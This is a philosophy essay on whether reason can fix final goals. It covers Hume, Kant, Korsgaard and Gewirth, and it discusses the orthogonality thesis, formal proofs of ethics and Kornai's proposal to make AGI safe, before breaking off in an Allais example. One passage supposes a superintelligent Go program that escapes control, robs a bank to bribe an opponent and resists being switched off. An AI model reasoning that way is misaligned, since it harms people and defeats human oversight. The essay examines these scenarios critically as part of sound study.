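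Hume can easily explain the shopping example, because the desire to shop came from hunger. The pension example is harder for him to explain. A Humean will say that the man already wanted his whole life to go well, while Nagel will say that recognising a future need was enough to motivate him.

Pigden argues that Hume needs the stronger claim that belief never produces a new desire, except a desire for the means to something the person already wants. If a belief could produce a desire by itself, it could produce an action through that desire.

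Pigden thinks the stronger claim is false. Suppose a man watching television hears that there is beer in the fridge and immediately wants one. He may have had no desire for beer until then, but he was disposed to acquire one on learning that beer was available. Pigden distinguishes such dispositions from desires because they aren't aimed at any particular state of affairs, just as someone who likes chocolate need not want to eat any particular amount of it.

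Abstract proofs can give someone a new goal. When the philosopher Thomas Hobbes was forty, he came across Euclid's *Elements* in a library, read one proof and then the proofs it depended on, and fell in love with geometry. Bertrand Russell, who started Euclid at eleven, compared it to first love. Both wanted to study more, and neither seems to have wanted this as a means to a goal he already had.

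Pigden's most striking example is a calm desire. He would rather stay in his study than go on holiday, but he sometimes goes for the sake of his health. To explain this, a Humean has to assume that he desires his own long-term welfare. Pigden calls this the Vulcan desire, after the Vulcan farewell "Live long and prosper". The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid argued that nobody could be born with such a desire, because a person first has to believe that they last through time and can enjoy or suffer things later. People who have these beliefs tend to acquire the desire, and most want to live long and prosper for its own sake, so if Reid is right, their beliefs have given them a final goal.

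These cases seem to refute the claim that every new desire serves an older one. But they do little to show that a purely logical agent could acquire a goal. Most people who read Euclid do not fall in love with geometry. The proofs were the same for everyone, so the difference lay in the readers, and Pigden accepts that Hobbes and Russell must have had an unusual disposition. Reid seems to have thought that the disposition to care about one's own future is part of being rational, and Pigden leaves this undecided. If Reid is right, being rational involves more than logic.

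### What reason might require

Christine Korsgaard's *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) questions whether facts about motivation can settle the matter. It distinguishes doubt about whether reason has anything to say about ends (content) from doubt about whether reasoning can move anyone to act (motivation). Hume seems to use the second doubt to support the first, but Korsgaard argues that the second provides no independent reason for skepticism.

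Suppose that reason required people to give some weight to their own future good. A fully rational person would then be moved by the thought of it, and someone who was unmoved would be irrational to that extent. The fact that some people ignore their future good would not be enough to refute the requirement. Rage, grief and depression also stop people from taking obvious means to their own ends, and most philosophers do not conclude from this that reason never requires anyone to take the means. So we would need to know what reason requires before we could tell whether a person's failure to be moved is evidence against the requirement or a sign that the person is irrational.

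The same thing happens with belief. Carroll's Tortoise accepted the argument's premises but not its conclusion, yet few readers decide that the argument was invalid.

Korsgaard's reply undermines Hume's attempt to infer the limits of reason from psychology. It doesn't identify any goal that reason requires, and she didn't claim that it did. She later tried to identify one by arguing from what it takes to be an agent.

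### Indifference to Tuesdays

Derek Parfit looked for a preference that is irrational even though it rests on no factual mistake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a man who cares in the ordinary way about all his future pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He knows this in advance, and he doesn't believe that pain is less real on Tuesdays or that he will be a different person then.

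Parfit thinks it is plainly irrational to care less about agony on one day of the week than on another, because the day is no reason to care less. If he is right, preferences can be irrational in more ways than Hume listed.

Most people agree with Parfit that a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. This may be partly because it is hard to imagine someone who knows exactly how much next Tuesday will hurt and doesn't care, so readers may suspect that he is confused about something. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that once we describe his psychology in enough detail to make it coherent, he looks strange but no longer clearly irrational.

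The example counts against Hume only if reason can recognise that pain matters equally on every day of the week. Logic can't establish that, because "I will be in agony on Tuesday" and "I don't care about that now" can both be true. A purely logical agent would therefore find no contradiction in this man's attitude to Tuesdays, and could share it.

### Intelligence and final goals

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, made a related claim about machines, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means, roughly, skill at instrumental reasoning. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) illustrates the thesis with chess computers, which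 all have the same goal but differ greatly in ability. Bostrom's own examples vary the goal instead, such as a brilliant machine whose only goal might be to count grains of sand or to make as many paperclips as possible.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a machine that could alter itself and strongly wanted to be less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also limited to which agents are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then writing as if it made hostile machines likely. That would be a mistake, because how likely a goal is depends on how people build and train the machine.

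Hume's theory would support Bostrom's thesis by ruling out one objection to it. If a very intelligent machine worked out that cruelty is wrong, and that belief alone could make it stop being cruel, high intelligence might not be compatible with cruel goals. But Bostrom says his thesis does not presuppose Hume's theory. He thinks it is enough if an agent, however intelligent, can have some other desire strong enough to outweigh any motives its beliefs produce.

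*The domain of orthogonality*, an online essay, objects that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they would exclude a large part of the supposed range of intelligent agents. That follows only if the motive is strong enough, since a machine that felt only a slight pull from its moral beliefs could go on making paperclips. So Bostrom needs less than Hume claimed. He needs only that some sufficiently intelligent agents could either fail to reach certain moral beliefs or have other motives that those beliefs don't overpower. He doesn't need Hume to be right about Parfit's man either, because a machine that was indifferent to future Tuesdays could be superb at finding means to its ends, whether or not its indifference was irrational.

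#### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept the thesis as a claim about instrumental reasoning, but they object to using it to argue that AI might cause human extinction. That argument also assumes that AI may escape human control and become superintelligent, meaning better than people at nearly everything minds do. People can reflect on their goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win. A superintelligent machine could presumably reflect on its goals too.

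Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such machines suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and could realise that it won't win if someone turns it off. They also suppose that it would never realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the machine could have the first two thoughts but not the last two.

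Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can consider these thoughts without accepting them. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means more useful for winning at Go, then keeping a promise is not better, other things being equal, and an intelligent program won't believe that it is. If "better" means something else, such as breaking fewer of the Ten Commandments, the program can agree that keeping the promise is better and still not care.

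Häggström uses a paperclip-making machine to explain why reflection would rarely change a final goal. Suppose the machine considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce. Keeping its present goal will usually produce more, so the machine keeps that goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first machine would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

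The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't recognise, by some more fundamental standard, that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine which did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits this is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have such a stable final goal. He also says that most of his reasoning would fail if three claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it holds.

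The chess example seems to support Häggström more than his opponents. The adult lets the child win because she cares more about the child's enjoyment than about the game, so she is applying a value she already had. But his paperclip machine is an extreme case, with a single goal that it understands perfectly. People have many goals and often don't know how they rank them, so reflection can change those goals a great deal even if there is no objective morality. Häggström regards this flexibility as a sign that we are confused about what we want. A machine with many loosely ordered goals might have the same flexibility. Language models may be closer to this case than to the paperclip machine, since their developers don't usually write a single final goal into them.

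In a later chapter, *Philosophy of AI*, Müller still holds that general intelligence includes reflecting on which goals one should pursue. He adds that it is an open question whether something that isn't alive can have "real goals", which matter to the system itself and which it recognises as important after reflection. Häggström uses "goal" in a much weaker sense, to mean whatever an AI acts to achieve.

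### An agent with no final goal

A purely logical agent whose designers gave it no final goal would have no basis for preferring one action to another. It might still check proofs when someone typed them in, much as a calculator adds numbers. But it wouldn't try to stay switched on, because survival would be useful only for achieving a goal, and it would have no reason to switch itself off either.

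A machine without a goal couldn't reason its way to a first one in the way Häggström describes, because it would have no goal by which to compare the candidates. It might work out that something could be worth doing, and that inquiry was the way to discover what, but it would inquire only if it cared about doing what was worth doing. Pigden thinks most people want to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, and that they acquired this desire from parents who praised and punished them. A machine with this desire would already have a final goal, although it would have to find out what the goal required.

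Its designers could instead give it no goals, only one of the dispositions Pigden describes, so that learning some fact would give it its first desire, as reading Euclid gave Hobbes a new one. Its goal would then come from something it had learned, but with a different disposition it could have learned the same fact and wanted something else, or nothing.

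## Arguments that a rational agent must accept moral duties

Some philosophers think that any agent that acts for a purpose, even one as odd as counting grains of sand, has moral duties, because it would contradict itself by denying them. If they are right, a fully rational machine could not be ruthless, whatever goals its designers gave it. Immanuel Kant, Christine Korsgaard and Alan Gewirth gave the best-known arguments of this kind.

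### Kant's lying promise

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant looked for a moral law that would bind every rational being, and arrived at a test for maxims. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, including both the action and its purpose, as in "I will lie to get money". Kant held that people should act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as a law for everyone. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, points out that this differs from the Golden Rule, because a maxim passes if people could will that everyone act on it without contradiction, whether or not they would like that.

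Olson, a computer scientist, wrote the test out in formal logic and applied it to Karli, who wants money to travel. In plain words, the argument runs like this:

1. Karli intends to get money for a trip by falsely promising her friend Jan that she will repay it.
2. Suppose that everyone who wanted money for a trip made a false promise to get it.
3. Nobody would then believe such promises.
4. So Karli's false promise would not get her the money.
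5. But in acting on her maxim, Karli takes it that her false promise will get her the money.
6. So she cannot consistently will both her maxim and a world where everyone acts on it.
7. It is wrong to act on a maxim that one cannot consistently will for everyone.
8. So it is wrong for Karli to make the promise.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of contradiction step 6 describes. On the logical reading, Karli's promise becomes inconceivable, because the practice of promising would not exist in a world where everyone lied. But this reading doesn't rule out murder, because killing doesn't depend on any such practice and we can conceive of a world full of murderers. On the teleological reading, murder is ruled out because it conflicts with purposes that all rational beings have by nature, such as happiness, but this assumes that such purposes exist. Olson prefers the practical reading, which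 Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill defend and which the steps above follow. On this reading, the contradiction is that the action would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone did it. If Karli murders a rival candidate to get a job and keep it, her maxim fails because somebody would murder her in a world where every candidate did this.

In Olson's formal version, step 3 assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever makes a false one. This is untrue, because people still lend even though some borrowers lie. Olson accepts that promising survives occasional failures, and plans to add words such as "few" and "most" to the logic. That change would make the step plausible, but it would also make it a claim about how much fraud lenders will tolerate, which an agent would have to learn from experience.

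The test also rules out harmless maxims. Suppose a commuter takes the 6.40 train because she likes an empty carriage. If everyone who liked an empty carriage took the 6.40, it would be full, so her maxim fails in the same way as Karli's. A Kantian could answer that her real maxim is to travel at quiet times, and that if everyone did this, passengers would spread out over the day. Perhaps they would, but then the result depends on how the action is described, and the test includes no rule for choosing the description.

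The same freedom lets harmful maxims pass. Olson notes that if Karli describes murdering Jan as destroying a collection of cells, which is true but incomplete, her maxim may pass. Choosing the right description may therefore still require moral intuition, which Olson hoped to rely on less. Karli could also narrow her maxim to lying only on 29 February, which would hardly damage trust in promises. Olson avoids this by leaving circumstances out of maxims, although circumstances often matter morally.

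Some cruel maxims pass the test without any such trick. For example, a man who torments his dog for amusement would find it no less amusing if everyone who wanted amusement did the same. Kant did condemn cruelty to animals, but mainly because he thought it made people callous towards one another.

Kant also thought that people have a duty to help others, based on a different kind of contradiction. Suppose Karli's maxim is never to help anyone, to have more time for leisure. If everyone followed it, nobody would help her. Olson adds the premise that every rational agent needs somebody's help to stay alive, as all human beings do in infancy. Karli can't will anything if she is dead, so in willing a world without help she wills both that she is alive and that she isn't. The duty that follows is to help some people sometimes. Olson's premise is true of human beings, but a machine with solar panels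 and its own repair robots might need no help from anyone. It could then will a world without help and not contradict itself.

A more serious problem is step 7, the claim that it is wrong to act on a maxim one cannot will for everyone. Karli doesn't intend everyone to lie. She is counting on most people to be honest, so that Jan will believe her. "I will lie, most people won't, and so my lie will work" is consistent. The contradiction appears only when we require her to will the same maxim for everyone else, and a purely logical agent would need a reason to accept that requirement. Olson's system includes the requirement as a rule. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) similarly adds Kant's law as an axiom to an existing logic of obligation, using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and helps people find them. Both systems can work out what follows from Kant's law, but they assume the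 law rather than derive it from logic.

### Korsgaard's argument from choice

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tried to show that people are already committed to morality by the way they choose. Her argument is long, but its main steps are roughly these:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. They find reasons in descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being someone's mother or being a scientist.
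3. They could give up any one of these descriptions, but they need to have some, because otherwise they would have no reason to do anything. They have this need because they are creatures who choose by reflecting.
4. So anyone who treats anything as a reason must value herself as a creature who chooses in this way.
5. Reasons are not private, so what gives one person a reason can give others a reason too.
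6. So she must value the same capacity in everyone else.

To support step 4, Korsgaard follows Kant in saying that people take things to be important because those things are important to them, and must therefore take themselves to be important. The conclusion doesn't obviously follow. A registrar can marry couples without being married, so my choosing something might make it valuable to me even if my ability to choose had no value of its own.

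Critics have also attacked step 5. Suppose two women apply for the same flat. Both have small children and nowhere to live, so each can see that the other has an excellent reason to want it. But neither seems to make a mistake in reasoning if she thinks the other's need gives her no reason to withdraw.

Korsgaard's later book *Self-Constitution* (2009) puts more weight on what it is to be an agent, an approach philosophers call constitutivism. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) describes constitutivism as the attempt to show that being subject to certain norms is part of what makes something an agent. The rules of chess are similar, in that a player shouldn't move her bishop like a rook because she would no longer be playing chess. If some moral norms were part of acting in the same way, nobody could act and be exempt from them.

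Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that people can choose whether to play chess. He imagines a "shmagent", who acts much like an agent but lacks whatever the constitutivist says is essential to agency. Korsgaard, for example, thinks all agents aim to constitute themselves. If the shmagent is told that she can't count as an agent without this aim, she replies that she doesn't mind what anyone calls her, and asks why she should be an agent. She apparently needs a reason, and the norms of agency can't supply it, because she is asking why those norms should matter to her.

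Many constitutivists answer that nobody can ask from outside agency why they should be an agent, because looking for reasons is something agents do. Critics reply that people can be unable to quit a game and still have no reason to win it. For example, a prisoner whose guards make him play chess every evening may not care whether he loses.

Silverstein denies that agency is inescapable, but argues that questions about what one should do make sense only from an agent's standpoint. If so, the shmagent can't meaningfully ask her question from outside agency. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, thinks that constitutivists needn't show that there is any reason to be an agent. Being an agent could still give a person reasons, much as a man who had no good reason to become a father still has reasons to feed his child.

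These are fairly good answers to someone who demands a reason to be an agent. But a ruthless machine might never demand one, and the answers leave open what counts as an agent. If anything that takes effective steps towards its goals is an agent, then Häggström's paperclip maker is one, and it doesn't have to value its own power of choice, let alone other people's. If an agent must also value that power, then the paperclip maker is a shmagent, but it can still build factories. Korsgaard needs an account of agency that includes moral norms and that anything pursuing a goal must meet.

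### Gewirth's argument from purpose

Gewirth seems to need less. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he assumes only that his reader acts for purposes and can reason. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, outlines the argument using a summary by Deryck Beyleveld, one of Gewirth's main defenders. In slightly expanded form, it runs:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I want to achieve it.
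3. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being in order to act for it.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so every other such agent has it too.
7. So I ought to respect other agents' freedom and well-being as well as my own.

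Gewirth called the conclusion the principle of generic consistency. "Generic" refers to freedom and well-being, which he thought all action requires. Freedom here includes the long-term ability to control one's own behaviour, which a person loses in prison or slavery. Gewirth wrote the argument in the first person because he claims that each agent has to accept every step from her own point of view, and contradicts herself if she stops before the end. He doesn't start by asserting that anyone has rights.

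The first four steps are fairly modest. In step 2, Gewirth uses "good" in such a weak sense that a burglar regards getting into the house as good. He may overstate in step 4 how much freedom every agent needs, since a machine whose only goal was to shut itself down would need just enough freedom to do that. But most agents have longer plans and would want to keep their freedom until they had carried them out.

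#### From what I need to what others owe me

Most of the controversy is about step 5, where the argument moves from what I need to what other people ought to do. If two shipwreck survivors have a plank that will hold only one of them, each needs it in order to do anything else. But each can fight for it without believing that the other does wrong by fighting back. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). A person who needs freedom will want others to leave him alone, and may resist them if they don't, but he needn't believe in any rule that forbids them to interfere.

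Gewirth answered that I contradict myself unless I claim the right. If I deny that other people ought to leave my freedom alone, I have to accept that they may take it away, and so that I may be left without it. But I have already accepted, at step 4, that I must have it.

The answer depends on "must" and "may" contradicting each other, and here they don't seem to. A goalkeeper must keep the ball out if her team is to win, and she accepts that the striker may try to put it in. She isn't contradicting herself, because the "must" comes from her own aim and the "may" from the rules that cover both players. A defender of Gewirth can reply that the goalkeeper could give up football, whereas nobody can pursue any aim without freedom. That explains why freedom matters so much to the person who needs it, but not why that person's need should give anyone else a duty.

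Step 6 is stronger than it may look. An egoist might say that he has rights because he is unusually clever, and that people of ordinary intelligence therefore have none. Gewirth replies that the egoist would need freedom just as much if he were stupid, and would still have to claim a right to it. His claim therefore rests on his being an agent, and other people are agents too.

But this works only if "right" keeps one meaning throughout. Suppose step 5 means only that, for the sake of my purposes, I want everyone to treat my freedom as off limits. By the same reasoning, you want everyone to treat your freedom that way for the sake of your purposes, but I can agree that you want this and still ignore you. If step 5 instead means that everyone has a reason to leave me alone, then everyone, including me, also has a reason to leave you alone. But then step 5 no longer follows from what I need.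 Searle's derivation of an "ought" from a promise has a similar problem with the word "obligation".

Kornai quotes two critics. E. J. Bond complained that Gewirth reduces evil to a mistake in logic and wicked people to incompetent thinkers. Kai Nielsen thought that the conclusion had to be wrong and that the task was to find the mistake. Neither remark refutes the argument, since surprising conclusions are sometimes true. But Beyleveld himself says, in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012), that most of the response has been sceptical.

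### Checking Gewirth's argument by computer

Kornai (2014) called for a formal proof of Gewirth's argument that a computer could check. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) produced one in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. They first proved that each agent must say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In April 2019 they added a proof of a stronger conclusion, that each agent must say every agent has this right.

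Isabelle accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and definitions by its rules, so nobody can slip in a premise unnoticed. In everyday language, these are the axioms about agents, goods and obligations that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used:

| Axiom | Did Gewirth state it as a premise? |
|---|---|
| Anyone who is an agent from one point of view is an agent from every point of view. | No |
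| Anyone who acts for a purpose regards it as good. | Yes |
| Anyone who regards a purpose as good also regards as good whatever she needs for it. | Yes |
| If something is possible, then it ought to be so, given that an agent regards it as good by definition. | No |
| Every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose, and could have them or lack them. | Mostly |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. | Not in this form |
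| Somebody interferes with something exactly when it is not possible. | No |

They also defined a right, by which "Ann has a right to her freedom" means that it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with her freedom.

The proof begins with Ann acting for a purpose, which she therefore regards as good. She needs freedom and well-being for this purpose and would need them for any other, so she regards them as good by definition. Therefore she ought to have them, and it ought to be possible for her to have them. Interfering means making them impossible, so nobody ought to interfere, which is what it means for her to have a right. This reasoning doesn't depend on who Ann is, so it holds for every agent. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) reports that an ordinary laptop verifies the whole proof in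 less than a second.

They describe the problems they found and fixed in Gewirth's argument as minor. That seems too generous, because one of the axioms they added, that what an agent regards as good by definition ought to be so, contains the step critics dispute. The proof fails without this axiom. All the other axioms are true in a world where people act for purposes, value them and need freedom to achieve them, but where nothing is obligatory. Even "if something ought to be so, it ought to be possible" is true there, because nothing ought to be so. But nobody in that world has any rights, since a right is an obligation on others. A purely logical agent could therefore accept everything else in the table and reject Gewirth's conclusion without contradicting itself. The proof gets its "ought" from an axiom, as the is-ought gap would lead us to expect.

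Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the obligation in this axiom as instrumental, meaning that Ann ought to secure her freedom because her own purposes require it. But the formal symbol for "ought" doesn't record whose purposes an obligation serves or who has to fulfil it. Once the proof has established that Ann ought to have her freedom, one can use the same symbol to express that Bill ought not to take it away. This makes the step from Ann's needs to Bill's duties look smaller than it is.

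The axiom about interference is also odd. Taken literally, it implies that if a drought makes it impossible for a farmer to be well, somebody must be interfering with him. Critics may accept this as a simplification, and a better definition might serve the same purpose. But the example shows that Isabelle doesn't check whether an axiom is true.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked that their axioms are consistent. A program called Nitpick found a small imagined situation, with one individual and two possible worlds, where all the axioms are true. The proof therefore doesn't rely on a contradiction among the axioms, from which anything would follow. The check doesn't show that the axioms are true of people. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they weren't trying to defend Gewirth. They succeeded in their aim of showing that a computer can handle an ethical theory this complex.

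### Kornai's proposal for advanced AI

Kornai wanted a proof because he hoped it would protect humanity from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means machines that can act for purposes and reason about the consequences at least as well as people can. He doubted that any physical safeguard could hold such machines, so he looked to mathematics for a guarantee. No machine will ever square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its goals or intelligence, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. Kornai proposed to bind machines to morality in the same way. If Gewirth's argument were free of errors, he wrote, it would override the orthogonality thesis for every machine able to understand it.

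Kornai wanted only to limit the worst outcomes. A machine that respected the principle would not interfere with people's freedom and well-being, but it wouldn't have to work for their benefit or share their other values. He saw this as an advantage, since people disagree about those values. He also required no more than one error in 10<sup>64</sup> logical operations. Ordinary mathematics is far less reliable than this. By his rough count, at least one paper in a million contains a serious error, so he wanted a computer to check Gewirth's reasoning.

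The comparison with geometry fails in an important way, because a machine cannot square the circle but might succeed in enslaving people. If Gewirth was right, the machine would merely be inconsistent in doing so. Kornai acknowledges that the pain of contradicting oneself is fairly mild, and says that people feel it every time they eat another slice of cheesecake when they know they shouldn't.

As a remedy, Kornai suggests that more rational machines would restrain less rational ones. He hopes for a further theorem that any system of reasoning more powerful than one that proves Gewirth's principle would also prove the principle. Machines that rejected the principle would then be at a disadvantage. Kornai calls these ideas speculative and doesn't prove the theorem.

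A machine that accepted the principle would still have to recognise human beings as agents before it owed them anything. People have often avoided duties to their enemies by declaring them subhuman, and Kornai asks what would stop a machine from doing the same to us. He suggests building the ability to recognise agents so deeply into machines that they would not want to lose it, or proving that any rational agent ought to have it. He also thinks people should treat each other better, since a higher intelligence would have little reason to admire a species that lets some of its members starve.

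Nine years later, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, presented the idea as an alternative to alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match human values. They argue that safety should depend on rationality, because a machine may drift away from values people impose on it, but its rationality can only increase. They say Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have done the formalization Kornai asked for, but describe much of the rest as a research plan. The plan is to develop AI systems in an isolated environment where they can only prove theorems, so they have no way to make paperclips. The systems would start by simplifying formulas and work up through school maths problems to moral reasoning.

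Kornai and colleagues also expect these systems to contain something like drives, and they want to test whether the reasoning part should overrule those drives. But getting better at proving things wouldn't by itself make a system accept Gewirth's conclusion. A better theorem prover would derive the conclusion from his axioms faster, and would also more quickly identify which axiom it could reject without contradicting itself.

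### What each argument adds to logic

Kant's argument needs the premise that a rational agent acts only on maxims it could will for everyone. Olson defends this premise by pointing out that the imagined world differs from Karli's own only in that everyone acts on her maxim, so when she lies she is making an exception of herself. Kant also argued that a free will can't take its law from desires or from any outside authority, so all that remains is the idea of a law as such, which holds for everyone. Karli does seem unfair to Jan, but it is much harder to see why making an exception of herself is a contradiction, since she knows she is doing it and wants to.

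Korsgaard's argument depends on the premise that reasons are shared. To defend it, she draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no language could be private to one person, because its words would have no standard of correct use. She thinks that reasons can't be private either. If you call my name, you make me stop, or at least give me a reason to stop that I have to ignore if I walk on. If I am tormenting you and you tell me to stop, I can't hear your words as mere noise. This describes well how people usually respond to one another, but a purely logical agent could understand exactly what "stop" means, and know why you said it, without taking it as a reason to stop.

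Gewirth has to assume that others ought to let an agent have whatever it cannot help regarding as good. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that their version of this premise is the weakest they could find that makes the proof work. It applies only to things an agent must regard as good by definition, so it doesn't turn every wish into a duty for somebody else. Few things besides freedom and well-being would qualify, and an agent that didn't care about those would be giving up on all its other purposes. But an agent can care about them without believing in rights. For example, a machine could guard its power supply without thinking that anyone who unplugged it had done wrong.

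## What makes choices inconsistent

Philosophers who think that no single preference is irrational often still think that some combinations of preferences are. John Broome calls this the moderate version of Hume's view in his paper *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). An extreme Humean thinks that no combination is irrational either. A moderate Humean thinks it isn't irrational to prefer the world's destruction to a scratched finger, but that it is irrational to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When economists call people's choices inconsistent, they usually mean that the choices break a rule like the one against such cycles.

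### The axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known set of rules in 1944. The rules cover preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.

In the table below, X ≽ Y means that a person likes X at least as much as Y, and X ∼ Y means that she is indifferent between them. A lottery that gives her X with probability p and Z otherwise is written pX + (1 − p)Z. The wording of the axioms roughly follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

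| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can rank any two options, even if only as equal. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing X and Y with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change how she ranks them. | X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any p above 0 |
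| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, she likes some gamble between X and Z exactly as much as Y. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then Y ∼ pX + (1 − p)Z for some p |

Independence is the least familiar of these. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, and a café owner tosses a coin to decide whether she gets the drink she orders or a glass of water. She should still order tea, because if she gets water, her order makes no difference.

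Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To calculate expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A companion entry on expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She gives a utility of 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to carrying one and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 to her whatever the weather, while leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the utilities were 8, 4 and 2, she would rank the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would be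 worth 4.4 and taking it only 4. Her choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities, but not on the zero point or the unit, which are as arbitrary as those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

The theorem puts no limit on what a person wants. Hume's man with the scratched finger could satisfy every axiom, and so could a machine that wanted only paperclips. The theorem shows that anyone who satisfies the axioms has the same preferences as if she calculated expected utilities, but not that she actually calculates them.

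It also gives her no reason to obey the axioms. Someone with circular preferences can describe them without contradicting herself, so calling her irrational requires a further argument.

### The money pump

The usual argument is that someone could take all her money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who is considering three contracts:

- A is a full professorship at $5,000.
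- B is an associate professorship at $5,500.
- C is an assistant professorship at $6,000.

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gets a grander title for only slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. Suppose that she holds contract A and that the dean charges a dollar for every swap:

1. He offers her C in exchange for A and a dollar. She prefers C, so she pays.
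2. He offers her B in exchange for C and a dollar. She prefers B, so she pays.
3. He offers her A in exchange for B and a dollar. She prefers A, so she pays.

She now has the contract she started with and three dollars less, and the dean can begin again. (Gustafsson's dean is greedier and charges $20 a swap.)

She might foresee this. If she knows the dean will make exactly three offers, she can predict that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with A again, three dollars poorer. She would rather keep C, so she stops after the first swap. She has then paid one dollar for a contract she prefers to her old one, and nobody has exploited her.

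Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for a dollar to leave her alone with contract A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses that, he will offer to swap A for C. She reasons backwards. She would accept C at the last offer, so at the middle offer she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Her first decision is therefore between getting B and paying a dollar to keep A. Since she prefers A to B, even with a dollar less, she pays. Yet she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

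This argument assumes that her preferences don't change, that they are strong enough for her to pay something to satisfy them, and that at each point she considers only the options still open to her. It also assumes that it is irrational for her to knowingly pay for something she could have kept for free. Finally, it assumes that preferences are irrational if they would lead to such a payment in even one possible situation, however unlikely she is to meet such a dean. Gustafsson states these assumptions, and they are fairly plausible, but they aren't truths of logic. The academic can describe everything that happened to her without contradicting herself. A purely logical agent would have no reason to mind losing the money unless it already cared about money or something money could buy.

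### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people break the independence axiom. In this version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Choice | Option | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First | Gamble | $5 million | Nothing | $1 million |
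| Second | Eleven tickets | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second | Ten tickets | $5 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Many people take the sure million in the first choice because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing. In the second they will probably win nothing anyway, so they take the ten tickets and hope for $5 million. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person picks, so independence requires ignoring them. For the other eleven tickets, the two choices are identical.

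No utilities can fit this pattern. Let u(5), u(1) and u(0) be the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. Someone who prefers the sure million to the gamble must have

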